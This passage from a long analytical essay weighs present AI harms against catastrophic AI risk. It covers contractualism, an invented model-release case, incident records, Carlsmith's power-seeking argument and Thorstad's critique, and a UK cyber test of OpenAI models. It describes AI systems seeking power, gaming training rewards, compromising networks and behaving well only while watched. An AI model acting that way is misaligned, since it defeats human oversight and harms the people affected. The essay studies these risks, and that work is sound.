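This reasoning conflicts with how governments act, since they routinely protect people from unlikely disasters. Curran describes a volcano with a 0.05% chance of killing all 10 million people in a city. The government can pay engineers to remove the danger, which saves 5,000 lives on average, or spend the money on treating one dying man, Donald. Strict contractualism seems to require treating Donald, and Curran agrees that this is hard to accept.

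Her first reply is that a government can justify a whole programme of protection, because it expects to save lives across many volcanoes and floods. Her second is that governments know earthquake-resistant buildings and evacuation plans work, whereas nobody knows how to steer the far future. She admits that the first reply has gaps. If a programme has only a 70% chance of saving anyone, each person it might save still has a weaker complaint than Donald's, and a government could justify a useless project by adding it to a good programme.

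The point about reliable methods matters most for AI. Arthur's donation barely changes the risk, but a regulator who refuses to allow a dangerous model removes whatever risk that model carried, provided nobody else releases a similar one. If the model had a 5% chance of killing everyone, each person alive had a complaint about a 5% risk of death, which is not tiny. Curran says her argument holds whether the original danger is large or small, because it depends on how far an action reduces that danger. She is right, and this makes her argument much stronger against small donations than against a ban.

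Present-harm ethicists should also be careful about adopting contractualism. Rethink Priorities reaches a similar conclusion to Curran's, but it recommends the Against Malaria Foundation, because bednets give very poor people a large and likely benefit. It adds that contractualism doesn't require donors to put correcting injustices ahead of helping badly-off strangers. A child who is likely to die of malaria has a stronger complaint than a man whom hiring software unfairly rejects.

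Curran doesn't think she has refuted longtermism. A reader could equally conclude that contractualism is wrong because it ignores so much expected good. She wants a theory that forbids sacrificing one person to spare many people an inconvenience, but that still permits work on catastrophic risks. She suspects that no consistent theory does both.

### Do very high stakes create a duty?

Greaves and MacAskill argue that even people who reject utilitarianism should accept a duty to favour the far future. Their principle is that a person ought to choose one of the best available options when a great deal of good is at stake, doing so breaks no serious moral prohibition, and it requires comparatively little personal sacrifice. They think decisions about where to give to charity, and many decisions about public spending, meet all three conditions.

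The principle is plausible in ordinary emergencies. In peacetime people are free to spend their money on luxuries and stay at home with their families, but in a war they may have to give up both. *In Defense of Stakes-Sensitivity* calls the principle extremely modest, and adds that good people want to act well even where they have no strict duty.

Greaves and MacAskill reply to critics of aggregation with examples from public life. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could expect to make only a tiny difference to any other person, as could someone deciding whether to vote, join an important protest or cut their carbon emissions. They argue that at least some of these people have a duty to act, and that the obvious explanation is that the small differences add up to something very important.

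This reply is weaker than it looks because, as Greaves and MacAskill concede in a footnote, none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people, which Arthur would have to do. Heikkinen makes the same objection. A partial aggregationist can agree that people should vote and add that a voter who passes a dying person on the way to the polling station should stop and help.

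Heikkinen also objects that the size of the stakes isn't enough, because it matters how they are divided among people. Lying to a murderer to save ten lives seems right, but each of the ten has a far stronger claim to be saved than the murderer has to the truth, so the lie can be justified without adding their claims together. If preventing every broken fingernail in history required letting one person die, the total harm prevented might be enormous, but most of us would still save the person. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, also rejects the principle, and separately argues that the non-identity problem gives grounds to deny that the amount of good at stake in the far future creates a duty to favour it.

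A duty could also rest on future people's rights. Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, argues that distant future people already have at least some rights as "expected persons". That would answer anyone who thinks only living people can have claims on us, but it may not answer Curran, who accepts that future people have full complaints but considers those complaints weak.

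Greaves and MacAskill's principle also has a limit. They say that strong longtermism wouldn't have justified the guillotine, even if the French Revolution did a lot of long-term good, because serious prohibitions are absolute or nearly absolute. Refusing to release a dangerous model seldom breaks such a prohibition, but releasing a beneficial one might if it wrongs particular people. So the principle supports caution about catastrophe more readily than it supports releasing a harmful product for the sake of the future.

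### An invented release decision

The following case is invented, and so are all its figures. A company asks a government for permission to release a new AI model. Experts agree on three effects:

- By improving medical diagnosis around the world, the model will save about 100,000 of the 8 billion people alive. Nobody can tell in advance who they will be.
- There is a 1 in 100,000 chance that it will escape control and kill everyone.
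- A benefits office will use it to check claims, and it will wrongly cut off 3,000 people. All of them will come from a group of 30,000 claimants whose old records the model misreads.

If the government refuses, none of these things will happen. Four officials judge the application by different moral theories.

**If the official maximizes expected value and counts only existing people**, she approves the release. The risk of extinction amounts to 80,000 expected deaths (8 billion divided by 100,000), fewer than the 100,000 lives saved. She still approves it after counting the 3,000 wrongful decisions, because each would have to be worse than six deaths to outweigh the net gain of 20,000 lives.

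The second official calculates expected value and includes future people. With 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, the low figure that Greaves and MacAskill use, the expected loss is a billion lives, so she refuses. She would refuse even if the model saved a hundred million people.

**Ex ante contractualism.** The third official looks at each person's prospects. An average person gets a 1 in 80,000 chance that the model saves her life and a 1 in 100,000 chance that it kills her, so it raises her chance of survival by 1 in 400,000. Each of the 30,000 claimants gets the same improvement but also faces a 10% risk of wrongly losing her income. The improvement would outweigh that risk only if death were more than 40,000 times as bad as losing the income. The claimants have the strongest complaint, so the official refuses.

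**Rights.** The last official refuses the model until somebody prevents the wrong or puts it right, for example by having a caseworker check each file before payments stop. After the Dutch childcare scandal, he can't claim that such errors are hard to foresee. He refuses even though only 3,000 people are affected and the model would save many more.

If the chance of extinction is instead 1 in 10, all four officials refuse. The expected death toll is 800 million among living people, and 10 trillion if future people are included. Everyone on earth now has a complaint about a 10% risk of death, which is stronger than a complaint about a 10% risk of losing benefits. The rights theorist can object that the company is gambling with people's lives without asking them.

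The theories therefore disagree most when a catastrophe is very unlikely. A 1 in 100,000 risk is about ten times the risk Greaves and MacAskill give for driving 500 miles. How serious an official judges it to be depends heavily on whether they add it up over 8 billion people, add it up over trillions, or look at it one person at a time. A 1 in 10 risk is usually serious by any of these methods.

### How much depends on the numbers

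The officials disagree because of the case's figures, and small changes to the case can produce different verdicts. The table changes one or two features at a time. It assumes that the rights theorist tolerates a 1 in 100,000 risk of death as part of ordinary life but not a 1 in 10 risk, and that the ex ante contractualist allows no aggregation.

| Version of the case | Existing people | With 10¹⁴ future lives | Strict ex ante contractualism | Rights |
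|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | Release | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Company fixes the benefits fault | Release | Refuse | Release | Release |
| Wrongful cut-offs fall at random on all 8 billion people | Release | Refuse | Release | Refuse |
| The 100,000 saved are known patients who would otherwise die | Release | Refuse | Release | Refuse |
| Extinction risk is 1 in 10 billion | Release | Release | Refuse | Refuse |
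| Extinction risk is 1 in 50,000 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Extinction risk is 1 in 10 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Risk is 1 in 10, and the 100,000 are known patients | Refuse | Refuse | Release | Refuse |

If a company fixes the benefits fault, only the longtermist still objects. Making the model almost perfectly safe from catastrophe satisfies the longtermist, but the contractualist and the rights theorist still object. The company therefore has to do both if it wants everyone's approval.

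The official who counts only existing people rejects the model once the risk passes 1 in 80,000. That threshold depends on the benefits. If the model saved 10 million people, she would accept a risk of up to 1 in 800, and if it lengthened lives as much as Bostrom imagines, she might approve it even at 1 in 10. So the agreement at high risk holds only for ordinary-sized benefits.

The longtermist's refusal, in contrast, hardly depends on the figure of 10¹⁴ lives. She refuses whenever more than 10 billion lives are at stake, which is only 2 billion more than are alive now. She would still refuse if a constant 20% extinction risk per century limited the expected future to 40 billion lives. A better way to change her mind would be to show that the model reduces the risk of extinction from another cause, such as a pandemic, by more than 1 in 100,000.

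If the 3,000 wrongful decisions fall at random, the contractualist and the rights theorist reach different conclusions. Each person then has less than a one-in-two-million chance of losing benefits, and the model improves everyone's prospects overall, so an ex ante contractualist has no objection. Yet 3,000 people still lose their income through no fault of their own. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism can't explain why such victims should get compensation for the harm they eventually suffer. This is a serious gap in a theory that present-harm ethicists might want to rely on.

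The last row shows the worst result for any of the four. If 100,000 named patients will certainly die without the model, a strict ex ante contractualist would let the company take a 1 in 10 chance of killing everyone, because each patient gains a 90% chance of living and everyone else loses at most a 10% chance. A strict ex post contractualist would approve that gamble even when nobody can name the people it saves, because those people have the same strong complaint whoever they turn out to be.

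Hardly anyone would accept this, and partial aggregation avoids it. A person is allowed to refuse a 10% risk of death to save a stranger, so complaints about such a risk pass the sacrifice test and add up across 8 billion people. Heikkinen notes that Frick can also avoid it by treating the strongest complaint as only part of what makes an act right or wrong. With either amendment, contractualists can refuse the gamble. But if they add up complaints about large risks, they need to explain when a risk is too small for complaints about it to be added, and the sacrifice test gives no precise figure.

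In practice, AI models are released one after another, which affects some approaches more than others. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who puts the highest extinction risk he would accept from continued AI development at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each model separately, because after a few dozen releases at 2% each, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. Repetition is less of a problem for an official who weighs lives saved against lives risked, because the benefits add up too. An official with a fixed limit has to decide whether it covers one model, one company or the whole industry.

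Häggström also calculates the expected deaths from GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released when he wrote. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone gives 8,000 expected deaths, or 10 billion if 10¹⁶ future lives are included. He thinks the 8,000 should weigh very heavily, but he declines to say that the calculation alone makes a release wrong, because philosophers still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. He adds that nobody has reliable estimates of these probabilities for new models. In the invented case, the official who counts existing people makes opposite decisions at risks of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 50,000, and no test of an AI model can distinguish between these risks.

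## Recorded harm and forecast catastrophe as evidence

The four officials in the invented case knew the exact odds of every outcome. Real officials have to estimate those odds, and the two groups of ethicists offer them different kinds of evidence. Present-harm ethicists can usually cite harm that has already occurred, while catastrophic-risk ethicists have to argue step by step that an unprecedented disaster could happen, one that in the worst case would leave nobody alive to document it.

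### What the records show and miss

The AI Incident Database collects news stories and official statements about harms and near misses. In late September 2026 its newest entry was number 1,697, a rough guide to its size. Recent entries describe an Australian patient whose doctor's AI note-taker wrongly recorded that she used psychedelic mushrooms, and two American police officers who used number-plate cameras to track women they knew.

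Entries like these refute the claim that such harms are hypothetical, but they are poor evidence of how common the harms are. Editors can only add what a journalist or an official has written about, and nobody counts the appointments at which the note-taker made no mistakes. A jump in new entries may also only mean that the editors are catching up on older incidents. Local news covered one of the police cases in October 2022, but the database's editors added it in September 2026.

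It isn't always clear that AI was at fault, either. The police officers abused a system that was apparently working as designed. According to a report in Newsroom America, another tracker of AI failures had included a court case in which the lawyer denied using AI and the court never established that AI was responsible.

The biggest gap in the record of harm is harm that victims don't notice. A job applicant seldom learns that software rejected her application. Audits can find such cases because they examine all of a system's decisions, including the ones nobody complained about. The human rights institute found a pattern in the Dutch childcare scandal that no single family's file could have revealed. But an audit covers only one system, and the auditor needs access to its data.

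Court judgments are stronger evidence than news reports because both sides have had a chance to challenge the facts. But they are slow and cover only people who sue. Complaints such as those against OpenAI over users' suicides remain allegations until a court rules.

Companies know about many more incidents than the public does. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) cites an Axios report of tens of thousands of incidents at OpenAI and other companies involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Most of these incidents are not known to have caused real-world harm, and under the OECD's definitions many would be hazards rather than incidents.

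Some of the records concern loss of control over AI, which catastrophic-risk ethicists fear. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs a Loss of Control Observatory with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Its researchers logged 158 incidents in June 2026, 306 in July, and 1,664 in the year so far, according to a Chinese news report, 新浪网's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). The count could have nearly doubled in July because AI systems misbehaved more, more people were using them, or more people were reporting problems. Researchers also can't determine from a count of small failures whether a very large one is possible.

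### From capability to catastrophe

For that, catastrophic-risk ethicists need an argument. The best-known version comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who breaks it into six claims about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and act in pursuit of goals.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build aligned systems, whose goals are the ones people intended, than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
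4. Some misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

A forecaster gets an overall probability by estimating how likely each claim is if the earlier ones are true, then multiplying the six numbers. Putting every step at 90% gives a 53% chance of catastrophe, 70% gives 12%, and 50% gives under 2%. Moderate disagreement about each step can therefore produce overall estimates that differ by a factor of more than thirty. Carlsmith's own estimate in 2021 was about 5%, which he later raised to more than 10%.

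Published estimates vary about as widely as this arithmetic would suggest. Geoffrey Irving's figure is about 50%, Toby Ord's is 10% over a century, and Meredith Whittaker's "ghost story" implies something close to zero. Surveys don't settle the matter. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2022, the median answer was 5% for AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. It was 10% when the question specified that the cause would be a failure to control AI. The second outcome is one case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, but it is hard to treat either figure as a measurement when a change of wording can double the answer.

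### Would an AI system seek power?

The steps about misalignment and power are the most disputed. Both usually rely on the instrumental convergence thesis, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will all tend to pursue it. An AI system told to cure cancer and one told to win at chess could both benefit from more computers, and neither could finish its job if somebody switched it off.

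Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that agents will therefore pursue it regardless of the consequences. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe depends on what he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the much stronger claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently.

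One defence of the strong claim starts from the mistakes that AI systems make in training. Researchers rewarded one simulated agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to pursue the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems and that language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

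This test is weak evidence because a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question doesn't show what a more capable system would do when it could act. Thorstad himself notes that a system planning to disempower humanity would be unlikely to tell us. The behaviour of newer models is less reassuring. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in security tests that summer, models built by OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic got into real computer systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. These incidents show that a model can cause trouble outside a test without any desire for power.

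The other defence is a theorem about reward-maximising agents that Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021. In one of Thorstad's examples, an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room where it can move between several states. Shutting down is worth 3 to the agent and the best state in any room is worth 2, so it shuts down. If the rewards are shuffled at random among the states, the agent usually stays on, because only one state is shutdown and most shuffles put the highest reward somewhere else. Turner and colleagues showed that, in general, keeping more options open is the better choice under at least as many shuffles as closing them off. They conjectured that capable agents would also tend to gather resources at other agents' expense.

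Thorstad has three objections:

- **The theorem is about the wrong thing.** An agent can avoid being switched off without disempowering anybody. "Power" here means only being well placed to achieve one's goals, and those goals might include saving the whales.
- **The danger looks too easy to fix.** Suppose that engineers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. By the same counting, most agents would now choose Dreamland. If a clever agent would see that Dreamland is no better than shutdown, then counting states doesn't predict what it will do.
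- **Nobody chooses an agent's goals by shuffling.** Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. He could also blackmail or murder her, but adding crimes to the list doesn't make him any likelier to commit one.

The point about shuffling is the strongest objection to the theorem, because training is supposed to make some goals far more likely than others. Unless someone shows that training tends to produce dangerous goals, the theorem has little bearing on real systems.

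The strongest reply is that Carlsmith's fourth step requires only that *some* misaligned systems seek power, whereas Thorstad asks for an argument that a wide range of agents would. If companies run millions of agents, a rare failure could be enough to satisfy that step. But defenders of this reply still have to explain how a few rogue systems would defeat everyone else, including all the well-behaved AI, so step five then needs more support.

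Even if Thorstad's objections are right, more of the risk remains than his conclusion might suggest. If he persuades the forecaster who puts every step at 70% to cut the power-seeking step to 10%, her overall estimate falls from 12% to 1.7%. That is still 17 times the risk that Greaves and MacAskill assumed when they compared AI safety with bednets. His objections don't apply when a human supplies the motive, for example by using a model to attack a hospital's computers.

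### How soon

Carlsmith's first step is the easiest to check, and the evidence for it has grown quickly. On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its superintelligence scenario *AI 2027*, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The update forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. The term means roughly an AI system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

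Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. METR estimated that since October 2025 the combined test score of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, at about 29 points a year instead of 15. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Since 80% of a 90% gain is 72%, they calculated that progress was about 1.7 times as fast with AI's help as it would have been without it.

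Every number in that chain is uncertain. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), another Chinese news report, gives METR's 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8, and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions. If the true figure is near 1.1, there was hardly any acceleration for AI to have caused. METR concluded that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, but the public version of its report omits the specific evidence for this.

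The group's forecasts have also changed a lot. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would value more than all its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported little change. Less than three months later, they accepted a speed-up that had a probability of under 4% even in their most aggressive model.

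Their scenario had earlier erred in the other direction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared it with events and found measurable progress running at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to 75%. The group deserves credit for publishing its misses, which few people who quote a probability of doom have to do. Still, anyone planning around 2027 should expect the date to move again. Even a perfect forecast of capability would not settle the argument's steps about motive and loss of control.

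### Capability as evidence

A government can test what a model is able to do instead of waiting for victims or trusting a forecast. Britain's AI Security Institute published the results of one such test on 1 December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger security than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. The institute tested whether three OpenAI models could compromise it without human help. The figures below come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

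| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

As recently as April, the institute had reported the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

The conditions favoured the models because the institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave them a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) concludes that the result doesn't show that anyone using the public version could break into a real company. The result also doesn't show what the models would do unprompted, since breaking in was the task.

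Real attacks have also started to change, though less dramatically. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform hacking within months. In September, Martin reported that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that on 3 November officials were forecasting an "unprecedented rise" in incidents but still hadn't seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.

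These attacks were much less advanced than the Zero Energy runs. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that good basic security would have stopped nearly all the attacks. But the warning came about three months before the rise began and five months before the agency reported it, so an organisation that waited for recorded harm would have lost that time.

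### Where optimists and pessimists disagree

If the two sides disagree mainly about evidence, more evidence might bring them together. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tested this on 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview show popular with technologists. They used several language models to break each guest's argument about AI into premises, compare optimists with pessimists, and classify the contradictions between the two groups. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196.

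The researchers looked for root disagreements about existential risk, meaning those that wouldn't disappear if the speakers settled another one. About 40% concerned cause and effect, 26% forecasts, 19% present facts and only 11% values. For example, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

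Values seemed to matter more in arguments about AI companions, where guests disagreed about what counts as a real relationship. However, the sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

The study supports Bristow and colleagues' suspicion that the quarrel is largely about likelihood, but it compares AI optimists with AI pessimists, and present-harm ethicists can be very pessimistic about AI without expecting extinction. The study also recorded what guests believe about each risk, not which they would deal with first. So it would not show the official who thinks takeover research would work, but still pays the wronged families first, as disagreeing with anyone.

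Present facts made up 39% of the premises in the debate about extinction but only 19% of the root disagreements. The two sides mostly accept the same facts but draw different conclusions about what will happen next. This suggests that longer incident lists won't do much to settle the debate.

### Two rules for acting on evidence

Officials have to act before that argument is over, so they need a rule for how much evidence is enough. One option is to restrict AI only where somebody has demonstrated harm. This protects developers and users from restrictions based on speculation and lets officials check whether a remedy worked.

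The strongest objection is that such a rule can't prevent an unprecedented disaster, because clear proof that AI can kill everyone might come only when it does so. A defender can reply that smaller accidents usually come first and officials could act on those. That may be right, but it assumes the danger grows gradually and people can recover from the early failures. LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about these assumptions.

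Present-harm ethicists have their own reasons to object to the rule. In the Dutch case, the human rights institute's analysis came nine years after the risk model was introduced. Under a strict demand for proof, the families would have had to bear the harm for those nine years to supply the evidence. The duty Iason Gabriel describes, to test such systems before use, is incompatible with waiting for victims, so it would be unfair to treat this rule as the present-harm position.

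The alternative is to take precautions in proportion to the stakes, as people do when they insure a house that will probably never burn down. But when the stakes are humanity's whole future, this rule can justify almost anything, since even a minuscule probability produces an enormous expected loss. It can also justify opposite policies. One official could halt AI development because a superintelligence might kill everyone, and another could forbid the halt because a superintelligence might be the only way to stop the next engineered plague. Both can cite the same stakes, so the rule provides no basis for choosing between them.

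The precautionary rule needs a minimum standard of evidence to be usable. Officials could require a plausible account of how the disaster would happen, a test that could count against that account, and stronger evidence for more burdensome measures. The response to Zero Energy fits this standard quite well. The National Cyber Security Centre's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) appeared with the test result, and the agency told organisations to reassess their defences. That advice imposes little burden and is sensible even if no criminal ever obtains such a model, whereas banning the model would need a stronger case.

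The same standard is harder to apply to loss of control. Testers can measure whether a model can break into a network, but a power-seeking system would have strong reason to behave well while they were watching.

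## Whether the two priorities compete

People who disagree about the evidence could still divide the work, with some auditing benefits software and others testing models for signs that they would seek power. Many present-harm ethicists doubt the split would be that simple, because they think talk of extinction takes attention and resources away from the people AI is already harming. This complaint is older than ChatGPT, but it became common in 2023, after the open letters on pausing AI and on extinction. That June, an editorial in *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply, disputes that line.

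The complaint combines claims about what worries the public, what researchers study, who gets money and what governments do. Some of these claims could be true and others false, and the kind of evidence differs for each.

### The complaint in 2026

In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX urged a slowdown in AI development, saying that their tools might become an existential risk. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called such talk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She found the timing suspicious because people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. But by her own account that opposition was growing more than three years after the extinction statement, so any attempt by the executives to distract the public was not clearly working.

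According to Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Timnit Gebru thinks technology leaders market faulty systems as superintelligent while lobbying for self-regulation, so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws. She calls this "regulatory capture", meaning an industry's control of the rules meant to restrain it. One reply is that an executive who says his product could kill everyone also gives regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers material to use against him.

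Ethan Mollick, a business professor at Wharton, holds a milder version of this view. In *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, he told Mills (2026) that people should obviously worry about an apocalypse, but that the subject leaves no room for anything else. He wants governments to work now on encouraging companies to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them.

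Mollick assumes that attention is limited, which is true of any one person's day. But attention to extinction need not reduce attention to jobs. It could replace attention to an unrelated subject, such as football, or a frightening story about one AI risk could get people interested in the others.

### What the public worries about

The best test of this comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

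Some participants read five headlines, each with an opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

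If headlines about existential risk distract people from immediate harms, those who read them should rate these harms lower. The table gives the headlines' estimated effect in points on the rating scale. The adjusted *p*-value is roughly how often chance alone would produce an effect at least that large, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

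| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
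| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines had the intended effect, since people who read about extinction thought AI more capable of causing it. In the first study, they also thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm, the opposite of what we would expect if the headlines had distracted them from it.

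The only result that favors the critics is the 0.42-point drop in Study 2, which narrowly misses significance. It didn't reappear in the larger Study 3. The uncorrected *p*-value there (0.45) implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a true drop of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale would be surprising. Participants in Study 3 also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read, and thought the two would be about equally serious if they happened.

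This is decent evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage. The control group had presumably already seen the coverage of 2023, so the experiments measured only the effect of five more stories. Participants could also rate both kinds of risk highly, so they didn't have to choose between them.

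A survey experiment also provides little evidence about funders or legislators. A foundation with one grant to give has to choose between applicants, and a committee with time for one hearing has to choose its subject. A person moving a slider on a website doesn't face that kind of choice. Lobbyists, whose influence Gebru complains about, could also be steering legislators away from present harms even if no voter had ever read about extinction.

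Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) did force people to choose in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a message test from October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, people picked the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, inequality and mental health did poorly, and existential risk came last.

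The researchers campaign for governments to regulate AI, partly because it might cause human extinction, so this result did not favor their cause. They also report that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero throughout the extinction warnings and rose only in late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. On this evidence, present harms were drawing more public attention than extinction risk, at least as of 2025, which is the opposite of what Mollick claims.

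A weapon of mass destruction is also a catastrophic risk, so people may have been put off more by vagueness than by scale. A message can also be compelling without leading people to act. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain, and they seldom connected the problem with politics.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children to build demand for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks. This reverses the distraction claim, since concern about present harms would build support for work on extinction. Present-harm ethicists might reasonably be wary, because public anger about layoffs could help pass a law on testing frontier models that does nothing for anyone who was laid off. The campaigners also run a risk, since voters who get a child-safety law may be satisfied and stop pressing for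 rules on catastrophic risks.

### What researchers study

Researchers on the two sides mostly ignore each other. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers published up to July 2025. Of these, 1,775 came from the two main AI ethics conferences. The other 1,780 were on AI safety and came from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

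They had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, score each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement and integration. Engagement measures how seriously a paper deals with the other field's positions, from 1 for a paper that never mentions the other field to 4 for one mainly about the relationship between the fields. Integration measures how far a paper combines the two, from 1 for a paper that stays within its own field's way of thinking, or treats the other field only as an opponent, to 4 for one that builds something that serves both. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, so the papers fall into four groups according to whether each score is high or low. The counts leave out 19 papers whose full text was not online.

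| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Low engagement** | Disengagement: 3,373 papers (95.4%) | Compartmentalised coexistence: 72 |
| **High engagement** | Radical confrontation: 32 | Critical bridging: 59 |

A coexistence paper accepts that the two fields' concerns are connected but doesn't discuss the other field's arguments. A confrontational paper might argue that fears of losing control of AI assume it works far better than it does. AI ethics researchers wrote 26 of the 32 confrontational papers, and AI safety researchers wrote the other 6. Safety researchers wrote 38 of the 59 bridging papers.

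The exact counts are uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand, and at first their agreement with the model was only moderate (0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the later figures are less independent. They also checked only 100 of the papers that the model had classified as disengaged. If the model was wrong about just 1% of all the papers it classified as disengaged, about 34 papers belong in another group, a large number compared with the 163 papers in the three smaller groups combined.

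Still, no plausible correction would change the main finding that most of these papers don't engage with the other field. Most have no reason to. Someone proving a theorem about fair lending, for example, needn't bring up AI takeover. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, which seems too strong for a category that includes every paper on a narrower subject.

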